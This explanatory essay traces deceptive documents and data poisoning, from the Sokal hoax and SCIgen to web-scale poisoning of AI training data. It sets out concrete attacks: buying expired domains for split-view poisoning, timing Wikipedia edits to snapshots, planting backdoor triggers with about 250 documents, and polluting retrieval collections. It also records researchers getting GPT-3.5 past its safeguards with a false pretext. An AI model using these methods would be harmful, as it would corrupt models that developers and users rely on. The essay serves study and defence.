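In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published "Transgressing the Boundaries" in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. The paper argued that physical reality is at bottom a social and linguistic construct and that even the value of pi depends on history. Sokal quoted real theorists accurately and linked their words with physics he knew was absurd. He revealed the hoax in the magazine *Lingua Franca* soon after the issue came out.

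Sokal submitted one paper to one journal, which accepted it, so the hoax can't show how often such papers are accepted, in cultural studies or elsewhere. *Social Text* did not use outside reviewers at the time, and its editors said that they had asked for cuts, which Sokal refused. The hoax does show that plausibility depends on the reader. A physicist would have rejected the science at once, but the editors recognised the vocabulary, the cited authors and the political sympathies, and the paper carried a real physicist's name, which gave them a reason to trust the rest.

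In 2005, three MIT students released SCIgen, a program that writes meaningless computer science papers. It fills templates for sections and sentences with phrases chosen at random from lists, then adds graphs and references. The students sent two of its papers to a conference, which rejected one and accepted the other without review. Other people later used the program, some apparently to lengthen their publication lists. In 2021, Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé reported 243 published papers containing SCIgen text and estimated that there were about 75 such papers per million in computing.

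This is a rate among published papers. Nobody knows how many SCIgen papers were submitted, so nobody can calculate what share was accepted. SCIgen's sentences are grammatical, but a computer scientist who reads a paragraph will see that it is junk. Publication is therefore good evidence that no competent person read the paper, but not that SCIgen can deceive someone competent who does.

In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (*Science*, 2013), the science journalist John Bohannon described sending versions of a fake paper to 304 open-access (free-to-read) journals, most of which charged authors a fee. Each version claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells, and Bohannon changed the chemical, the lichen, the cancer and the invented African authors each time. The paper looked ordinary but had fatal errors. It claimed that higher doses had a larger effect, but its graph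 showed the same effect at every dose. It also claimed that the chemical made radiation more effective against the cells, but the comparison cells had received no radiation.

By the time he wrote, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, so 62% of those that reached a decision accepted it. About 60% of the decisions came with no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that visibly reviewed the paper, 70% accepted it, and most of their comments were about layout and language. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway.

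The sting shows that a paper in the right form could get past many journals that claimed to check its substance. Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so the results don't show that open-access journals were worse. He also drew many of his targets from a list of publishers already suspected of taking fees without reviewing papers. He meant the errors to be easy for a competent reviewer to find. If a paper looked sound and its one invented measurement matched its graph, it would be a harder test, because a reviewer might have to repeat the experiment to catch the invention.

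### Data voids

In 2018 Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, and danah boyd, the founder of the research institute Data & Society, published a report called *Data Voids*. They gave that name to search terms for which there is little relevant material, or only bad material, so that a few planted pages can fill the top of the results. The same lack of good material protected Bicholim and Kashin.

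In an expanded 2019 version, Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five situations. Breaking news creates a void because people start searching before reporters have published. Few people had reason to search for Sutherland Springs, Texas, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people online were trying to link the gunman to left-wing activists while journalists were still finding out who he was. Manipulators can also coin a term, fill the web with pages about it and then get the public to look it up. Their example is "crisis actor", a phrase that conspiracy theorists used for supposedly fake victims of shootings.

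Other voids develop without anyone planning them. Some form when people keep searching for an old term that reputable writers have dropped. Others form when groups with different politics use different words for the same thing, so each finds only its own side's pages. Some also form around hateful or conspiratorial ideas that few serious writers address in the words people search for.

The two authors argue that search companies cannot solve the problem alone, because someone has to write good pages to replace the bad ones they remove. It is hard to know in advance which pages people will need. When the subject is invented, people have even less reason to write a correction until the hoax is known. A researcher later exploited this lack of corrections with bixonimania, an invented disease that chatbots described as real.

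### Google's planted search results

Google had used voids of this kind to test a rival search engine before the term existed. In the summer of 2010, its engineers looked at search results for a misspelling of "tarsorrhaphy", a rare operation on the eyelids. Google corrected the spelling and showed pages about the operation. Bing at first had no results, but later showed Google's top result without correcting the spelling, which made Google suspect that Microsoft was copying its results.

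The engineers then made up about 100 search terms that nobody was likely to type, such as "hiybbprqag". For each term, they made Google show a real but unrelated page as the top result. The page for "hiybbprqag" was a seating plan for a theatre in Los Angeles. In December 2010, twenty engineers took home laptops with Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser and Bing toolbar, typed the terms into Google and clicked the planted results. Within a few weeks, Bing returned the same pages for some of the terms. Google published the experiment in February 2011 and accused Microsoft of cheating.

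Microsoft replied that it did not copy Google's results. Users who agreed to share their browsing data sent Microsoft a record of their searches and clicks on any site, and Bing used this record as one of more than a thousand ranking signals. Google's trap could not settle whether that amounts to copying, but it showed how the false association between a nonsense word and a theatre passed from Google's page into Bing through the engineers' clicks, without anyone at Microsoft choosing it.

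Only seven to nine of the 100 terms worked, and those successes depended on Bing having no other signals for a word that no web page contained. In an ordinary search, other signals would have outweighed a few clicks from twenty people.

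## Poisoning machines that learn from text, 2008 to 2023

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that a stranger could ruin a spam filter by sending it spam. Their attack emails were junk that no reader would have believed. In 2010, Google's engineers taught Bing a false association by clicking on planted results. By 2023, researchers could generate convincing fakes for a few cents each and had found ways to get altered content into the datasets used to train large models.

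### How ordinary words broke a spam filter

SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, learned from emails that people had labelled as spam or legitimate. It gave every word a score from 0 to 1. Leaving out an adjustment for words that the filter had rarely seen, the score was:

word score = s ÷ (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam emails that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. SpamBayes combined the scores of up to 150 of a new message's most informative words into a single number, also from 0 to 1. By default, it classified messages above 0.9 as spam, those at or below 0.15 as legitimate, and the rest as "unsure".

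The attacker fills emails with ordinary words and sends them to the victim. The emails are unwanted, so the victim correctly labels them as spam. When the filter next retrains, it raises the spam score of every word in them. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam emails and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its score is about 0.05, a strong sign of legitimate mail. After 101 attack emails containing the word, its score is 0.51, so it no longer helps the filter distinguish spam from legitimate mail. The scores of rarer words rise more. A word that appeared in ten legitimate emails and no spam would go from 0 to 0.91, so a legitimate message that used several such words would look like spam.

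Nelson and colleagues tried this with a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words, and then with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real email. With 101 Usenet attack emails in a training set of 10,000, or 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The researchers judged that such a filter would be useless to most users.

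The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack, because each attack email was enormous. With 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail. Researchers now usually measure the poison rate of a language model's corpus by amount of text, and by that measure the training set was about 86% poison.

A second, "focused" attack needed much less text but more knowledge of the target message. To block one expected message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract, the attacker sends spam containing the words likely to appear in it, including the names of the rival's products and staff. The researchers tested the attack on 20 target messages, with 300 attack emails sent to an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in each target changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

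Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter with and without each new email, compares the two on a sample of known messages, and discards the email if it makes the results much worse. This caught every dictionary email and wrongly rejected none of the ordinary spam. It could not detect the focused attack, because those emails affected how the filter classified a message that had not yet arrived. Plausible false documents raise the same difficulty, since a model that has learned one wrong fact can still do well on a general test.

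Another defence adjusted the thresholds for spam and legitimate mail to fit the poisoned scores. Legitimate messages were no longer marked as spam, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure".

### Fake documents made by machine

The SpamBayes attack did not require anyone to believe its emails, but forgers who wanted to convince a reader still had to write their documents by hand, as Sir Archibald Nye did for Operation Mincemeat. In *FORGE*, Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues (2019) proposed automating this work for use against thieves. They assumed that hackers would eventually break into any large company, and looked for a way to make the stolen files take more effort to use.

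FORGE surrounds each real technical document with wrong versions of it. If a company stored nine fakes with every real design, a thief who could not tell them apart would pick the real one a tenth of the time. Scientific American gives the example of a hacker looking for the formula of a new drug among many decoys.

To make a fake, FORGE identifies "target" concepts in the original document and replaces them with others. In a description of a chemical process, for example, it might swap one solvent for another and leave the surrounding text alone, so that a document written by a real chemist now contains a step that would fail.

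V. S. Subrahmanian, one of FORGE's designers, later tried to correct a weakness in the method with a new group of colleagues. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that FORGE chose its targets before checking whether good replacements existed, so some of its substitutions were poor. The new system, WE-FORGE, chooses the target and the replacement together. It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close to one another. According to SciTechDaily, it also removed the slow job of preparing a guide to the concepts in each technology. In Dartmouth's *Cybersecurity Researchers Build a Better ‘Canary Trap’* (2021), Subrahmanian says that a fake has to be similar enough to the original to be plausible and different enough to be incorrect.

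Abdibayev and colleagues tested WE-FORGE on people, using computer science and chemistry documents, and concluded that it deceived them. A thief is more likely to misjudge a document by reading it than by trying out its recipe in a laboratory. But trying it out takes time and money, which FORGE's designers wanted thieves to spend.

Both systems needed a real document to alter. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, could write new text from a single opening sentence. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) says such models let anyone produce realistic fake text, because people could download them already trained, for free.

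### Fake threat reports, 2021

In 2021 a group of cybersecurity researchers used GPT-2 to write false threat intelligence. Threat intelligence consists of reports about hacking groups, attacks and software flaws, which security staff read and some defence systems collect automatically. The researchers trained the smallest version of GPT-2 further on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports. The training took 23 hours. They then gave the model the first sentence of a real report and let it write the rest.

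One result described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, as Russian and based in Moscow, then gave a partly accurate account of what the group does. Another named a real website add-on but gave the wrong version number and the wrong kind of attack.

Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each read 56 samples, half of them fake. They could not use a search engine, as they could have at work. They accepted 79% of the fakes as true and 74% of the genuine reports, so they were right 47.5% of the time overall, slightly below chance. The experts accepted most of what they read and could not tell the two kinds apart, so the result doesn't show that they found the fakes especially persuasive. The fakes they caught tended to contain more language errors, which better models have since largely eliminated.

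The researchers then fed a fake report about the SolarWinds hack to a program that extracts information from threat intelligence and stores it in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. In the hack, attackers had used a company's network-monitoring software to get into its customers' systems. The report falsely described a user clicking an icon to connect a "killswitch service" to a target. The program recorded "clicks an icon" as a method used in the hack. When the researchers queried the database for campaigns that had used that method, it returned SolarWinds.

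This was a single worked example, in which the researchers gave the text directly to the program and never posted it online. It shows that the program did not check what it stored, but not how often such an attack would succeed. An attacker using GPT-2 also could not choose which fact would be wrong, because the model continued a text with whatever words were likely to come next.

### Polluted sources for question-answering systems, 2023

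Later language models followed instructions, so an attacker could choose which false claim a document would support. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write documents supporting false answers to particular questions. They then added these documents to the collections that question-answering systems search. Each system had a retriever, which finds relevant passages, and a reader, which produces an answer from them, so the experiment is an early test of poisoning through retrieval.

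One question asked how effective a COVID-19 vaccine would have to be, at minimum, to satisfy the hopes that Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, held in June 2020. The right answer was 70% to 75%, and the planted answer was 50%. The researchers produced fakes in four ways:

- They asked GPT-3.5 for a background document without mentioning any false answer, so that errors came only from hallucination.
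- They gave it the false answer and asked for a document in support.
- They gave it a real article and asked it to change as few details as possible to support the false answer.
- They asked it to restate the false answer in ten different ways.

They used 1,500 questions to be answered from Wikipedia and 1,534 questions about COVID-19 to be answered from news articles. For each question they added one fake document, and they tested each kind of fake separately. The fakes never made up more than about 0.1% of the collection. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly by the system that did best of the four on the Wikipedia questions.

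| Fakes in the collection | Wikipedia questions | COVID-19 news questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 23.6% |
| Hallucinated documents | 47.4% | 20.1% |
| Documents written for a false answer | 42.3% | 15.7% |
| Real articles with minimal changes | 42.8% | 19.3% |
| False answer restated ten times | 30.5% | 11.7% |

The worst result came from a different system, whose retriever, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Its accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell from 28.2% to 3.5% when the researchers added the restated answers. This relative drop of 87% is the paper's headline figure. The scoring counted every wrong answer alike, so the drop doesn't show how often the system gave the planted answer rather than another wrong one.

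The least plausible fakes did the most damage. A page that repeats one claim ten times would look odd to a person, but it contains almost nothing except the words of the question and the false answer, so BM25 ranked at least one such passage in its top ten for 97% of the Wikipedia questions. Pan and colleagues conclude that people and machines are misled by different things. An attacker might still prefer the natural-looking article, because a filter can easily detect repetition and a human editor may see the page first.

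Most kinds of fake document harmed performance more on the news questions than on the Wikipedia questions, which the researchers link to a shortage of good sources. The first 100 passages retrieved from the clean collection included one with the right answer for 83% of the Wikipedia questions, but for only 58% of the news questions. False documents about thinly covered subjects therefore had less competition, as the idea of a data void would predict.

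In a small test, three college students tried to tell 50 of the documents written to support a false answer from 50 matching Wikipedia passages. They were right 57% of the time and improved with practice, so a reader new to the task might do worse. Each 200-word fake cost between one and four US cents, so one for each of the 1,500 Wikipedia questions would have cost between $15 and $60.

Pan and colleagues tried several remedies:

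- A classifier trained to recognise machine-written text did very well on fakes like those it had trained on, but was little better than guessing when its training examples came from elsewhere. It would also have missed a lie written by a person.
- A warning in the prompt that some passages might mislead helped with one kind of fake, made no difference with another and did harm with the articles that had minimal changes.
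- Retrieving more passages, to dilute the fakes, hardly helped, because the reader relied on a few that closely matched the question.
- The best remedy divided the passages among five readers and took a majority vote. Against the restated answers it raised accuracy from 23.7% to 29.0%, still well below the 37.1% that the same retriever and reader achieved with clean sources. It also multiplied the cost of each answer.

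### Split-view poisoning

Pan and colleagues put their fakes straight into the collection, but a real attacker has to find a way to get them there. Hundreds of papers on data poisoning had simply assumed that this was possible. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) presents two methods an outsider could use, both of which exploit the time between a change to a web page and the moment someone copies it.

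The first method works against datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, is a list of about 400 million web addresses of pictures, each with a caption. Its makers did not distribute the pictures, which makers of such datasets generally avoid because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users have to download the pictures from the original sites. The makers may have seen a photograph of a dog at an address in 2021, but someone who visits the same address two years later gets whatever the site returns then. The method is called "split-view poisoning" because the maker and the user have different views of the same dataset.

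An attacker can change what a site returns without breaking into it. People rent domain names, and if they stop paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner can put a different picture at the old address, and the link in the dataset will still lead to it. The caption stays the same because it is part of the list.

The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets, found which had expired and checked what they would cost. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 pictures. The same sum would have given control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, a larger dataset of the same kind. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.01% to 0.61%, according to the table in the 2024 revision, which also covers three newer datasets. The revision's text still gives 0.02% to 0.79%, apparently from before the table was updated. Older datasets were generally more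 exposed because more of their domains had expired. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and $1,000 would already have given control of 0.1% of its pictures on the day of its release.

This kind of attack only affects people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled from that dataset and those addresses made up at least half of its requests. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They poisoned none, and answered every request with an error message. They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, but found only a domain trader whose site served advertisements in place of pictures.

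They then tested whether controlling the pictures, but not the captions, would be enough to change a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they took 1,000 pictures whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and replaced them all with one unrelated image. They did this for ten words, each with its own image, and trained a model on the result. For six of the ten words, the model labelled the substituted image with that word. In a similar test, about 90% of the harmless images they chose set off a filter for sexual content. Each image replaced about 0.00025% of the dataset, far less than the 0.01% that earlier work had led them to consider sufficient.

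These results are for models that match images with captions, and they don't apply directly to teaching a language model a false fact. Experiments in 2024 and 2025 measured how much poisoned text an attack on a language model needs. Split-view poisoning is also less of a threat to text corpora built from Common Crawl, because the archive saves the pages, so later changes to a site don't alter the saved copy.

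### Frontrunning

The second method suits sources that do save copies, if an attacker knows when they will save them. Wikipedia asks people not to crawl its live pages and instead offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia for download. Volunteers often undo a malicious edit within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably miss the snapshot. But if the attacker edits an article just before the copying program reaches it, the snapshot will contain the edit even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues call this "frontrunning", because the attacker acts before the moderators can.

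The timing turned out to be easy to predict. At the time of the study, the English Wikipedia began a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and published its progress. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its share of the articles in order of their identification numbers, and the whole job took nearly a day. The speed barely changed from one snapshot to the next, which gives a simple estimate:

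expected copying time = start of this snapshot + (copying time last time − start of last snapshot)

If the program copied an article 9 hours and 40 minutes after starting last time, it should do so again. Wikipedia doesn't publish when each article is copied, but it publishes the time of every edit. The researchers could work out when the program had copied an article by checking which edits to it and its neighbours in the queue were in the last snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour, on average, of when the article is copied.

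Next they needed to know how long a bad edit survives. From 18 months of edit records, they found that about 32% of the edits that somebody reversed had lasted more than an hour. An attacker who edits too early gives the volunteers time to act, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. For a given lead time, the expected success rate is the average, over all articles, of:

(1 if the edit comes before the copying, otherwise 0) × (chance that nobody has reversed it by then)

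With the best lead time, this came to 6.5% of articles. The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found that 22 were easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable.

Carlini and colleagues did not estimate the cost of frontrunning. Anyone can edit Wikipedia for free, so an attacker would mainly need accounts and effort. The researchers calculated the 6.5% figure without making any edits themselves. The calculation is cautious about timing, since it uses the end of each estimate least favourable to the attacker. But it ignores the bans and editing limits that would stop anyone who tried to alter thousands of articles in a day, and the researchers accept that an attacker would be unlikely to reach that figure. Changing a few chosen articles would be more realistic.

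The calculation is also based on edits that somebody noticed. A plausible false edit may not need to be timed to a snapshot. The "Brazilian aardvark" stayed in the coati article for nearly six years, and any snapshot from that period could have included it. Frontrunning matters most for cruder changes, which editors would catch quickly. Once a false edit is in a snapshot, its effect can last because developers keep using old snapshots, as happened with *Olmo 3*.

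### Defences, and what the maintainers did

Carlini and colleagues recommended cryptographic hashes as a defense against split-view poisoning. A hash is a file's fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. The maker of a dataset publishes a hash for each picture, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match its hash.

The defence stops the attack but discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners had resized or re-encoded most of the others for innocent reasons. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the original's hash.

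The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets before publishing. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, now come with hashes. The team also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they had logged. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. After the paper's first version came out, three large datasets were released without hashes.

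For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order over a full day, so that an attacker couldn't predict when a given article would be copied. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, the researchers calculated that the random order would protect about 89.5% of articles, provided the attacker didn't keep restoring the edit. A more thorough option was to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

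None of these defences catches a falsehood that was there from the start. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was listed, so a document that was already false can pass the check. A waiting period helps only if an editor recognises the edit as false, and Carlini and colleagues concede that changes that look valid to a human reviewer would get through.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference in 2024 objected instead that the attack worked only where standard protections were missing, so it revealed no new flaw. The researchers answered that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these protections, and that their measurements showed why maintainers might prefer not to use them. That is a good defence of the paper's practical value. The reviewers also doubted whether poisoning would remain feasible at scale, which is harder to settle without attacking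 a real dataset.

The paper offers much less for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors whose corrections a crawler could wait for. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if many different websites carry it, which would force an attacker to control more sites. But agreement between sites can be weak evidence, since several news outlets printed a false forename for Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg after one anonymous edit to Wikipedia. An attacker also may not need to own any sites. Graf and colleagues later studied planting text on other people's pages through public comments.

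## How much false text it takes to change a model, 2024 to 2025

Carlini and colleagues had found ways for an outsider to get altered content into a training set, but they had not measured how much false text a language model must be trained on before its answers change. Between October 2024 and October 2025, three groups of researchers measured this by adding poison directly to training data and training models on it. Their results don't show whether the poison would have survived a developer's filters. Graf and colleagues later tested that with planted comments.

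### Four attacks at 0.1%

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models. In the poisoned runs, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, came from a simulated attacker. They then turned each model into an assistant by training it first on helpful and safe answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They put unpoisoned models through the same process for comparison.

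The poison consisted of short invented chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers tried four aims and trained separate models for each.

| Aim | Trigger phrase | What the poisoned chats showed | Result after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | The assistant answers with random characters | Up to 100% of answers to prompts with the trigger were gibberish |
| Revealing the prompt | Yes | The assistant repeats the text it was given | Models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
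| Jailbreaking | Yes | The assistant complies with a harmful request | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | No | The assistant favours the attacker's choice in a comparison | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

For belief manipulation, the researchers chose 50 comparisons of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 of facts. In the factual comparisons, the attacker's answer was always wrong, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each comparison. The researchers used 40 in the poisoned chats and kept 10 for the test. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative, which amounts to checking whether the ΔLL of Churina and colleagues has turned negative.

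The poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer in more comparisons than the clean models did, for both products and facts. When the researchers asked the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model whether Texas is larger than California, it answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave wrong areas for both states.

Dolma presumably contains plenty of text about Everest and Texas, so this is good evidence that poison in pretraining can outweigh true text on a well-documented subject. But it took 100 million tokens of poison, or a million for each of the 100 claims if the researchers divided them evenly. They had only 4,000 different questions, and the answers were about a sentence long, so the same chats must have appeared many times. A developer who removes duplicates would delete most of those copies.

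The researchers tried smaller amounts only with the gibberish attack, which they considered their most potent. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and still clearly worked at 0.001%. People sometimes cite their paper to claim that 0.001% is enough to poison a model, but the researchers did not test whether that amount could give a model false beliefs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the OLMo training data, so an attacker who poisoned 6.5% of Wikipedia, the estimate for frontrunning, would control about 0.27% of the whole, though Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone would reach 6.5%.

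### Medical misinformation in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used invented medical articles, which are much closer to plausible false documents than the artificial poisoned chats were. They worked with The Pile, a public training corpus, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these topics came up more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents.

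Most of the mentions were in PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers and abstracts, but many were in web pages from Common Crawl. The researchers classed Common Crawl as vulnerable to planted misinformation, along with other sources that strangers can add to without much checking, such as YouTube subtitles. They classed Wikipedia as stable because of its volunteer editors, but acknowledged that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed.

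OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles. The researchers got past its safeguards by telling it that the articles would help prevent misinformation. The articles read like ordinary research papers but recommended things contrary to accepted practice. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system that publicised the work, gives the example of an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Fifty thousand articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100 to generate.

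The team trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on 31.4 billion tokens. In the poisoned models, false articles on one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The researchers then tried smaller shares, and also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens. The smallest share that significantly increased harmful output was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model. That is about a million tokens, or 1,750 articles, which would have cost less than $4 at the reported price.

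To measure harm, the researchers gave the models short openings, such as a drug's name followed by the word "risks", and let them continue. Clinicians then reviewed hundreds of passages from clean and poisoned models and judged which could harm a patient. TechSpot reports that the heavily poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about medical subjects the false articles had not covered, and that at 0.001%, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Without the clean model's rate, this figure doesn't show how much of the error came from the poison, and even a statistically significant increase can be small.

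Alber and colleagues tried three ways to repair the damage. They told the model to keep to the best medical evidence, supplied it with the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts, and trained a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. But the models had no general instruction tuning, so they had not learned to follow instructions or make good use of supplied documents. The researchers acknowledge that a finished assistant might respond differently.

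### Why the medical benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. These tests cover a wide range of medicine, while the false articles dealt with a few chosen topics. The tests are also multiple choice, whereas the clinicians read open-ended text that the models wrote.

Another possible reason is that a small model trained on relatively little text does poorly on a difficult exam even without poisoning, so its score has little room to fall. The clean models that Zhang and colleagues trained, some of them larger than the medical models, scored between 21% and 25% on a hard multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give about 25%. If the medical models were also close to guessing, no amount of false text could have lowered their scores by much. The same benchmarks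 might detect more damage in a capable model.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for clinicians, takes the result as further evidence that benchmarks cannot be the main sign of safety. It also warns that, for systems that look things up or take actions, commands hidden in retrieved pages are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

### A screen for false medical claims

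Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks a model's answers against BIOS, a medical knowledge graph that other researchers had compiled from PubMed. The version the program uses contains 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations between them.

The program works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each as two terms and a relation, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache".
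2. A smaller language model matches these terms and relations to the closest ones in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program flags the claim if the graph doesn't contain that relation.

The program reverses the result for negative claims. The graph has no entry for aspirin treating a haemorrhagic stroke, so it accepts the statement that aspirin does not treat one.

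The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages in the test. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, and it classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless ones. In normal use, most answers would presumably be harmless. If one in ten were harmful and the screen made errors at the same rates, about 85% of the answers it flagged would be harmless.

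Missing facts probably explain some of these errors, since the screen treats any relation absent from the graph as false. When the researchers replaced BIOS with a vocabulary from the US National Institutes of Health with few relations of this kind, the share of flagged passages that were harmful fell to 72.1%. The screen could help a doctor decide which answers to check, but it raises far too many false alarms for a hospital to use it to block answers automatically.

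### The 250-document experiment

Neither study could show whether the effect of poisoning depends on the poison's share of the training data or on its total amount. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so a given share always meant the same amount of poison. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so if an attacker needs a fixed share, each new generation of models becomes harder to poison.

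Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI company Anthropic and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

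Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test this, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as the words in a text become less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken.

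Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had been trained on far more clean text by then.

The team found a similar pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They added it to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, starting from a version saved halfway through its training. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

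They also poisoned the later training of a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. A formula fits these results closely:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is safer for describing their results than for predicting others.

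Clean data can even help an attacker in this kind of later training. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers kept the number of poisoned examples at 600 and added clean examples of the same kind. The model then showed the planted trait more often. When they added general instruction data instead, the model almost never learned the trait.

### A fixed share and a fixed number

The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table uses documents of that length to show the practical difference in corpora of different sizes.

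| Corpus | Documents needed for 0.1% | Documents needed for 0.001% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (their 600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 71 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (their 13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 1,550 | 0.00016% |
| 2 trillion tokens (Llama 2) | 1.2 million | 11,900 | 0.000021% |
| 6 trillion tokens (about the size of the *Olmo 3* corpus) | 3.6 million | 35,700 | 0.000007% |

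An attacker would have to place millions of documents in a six-trillion-token corpus to make up 0.1% of it, but if 250 documents are enough, the attacker could write them in a few weeks without a language model.

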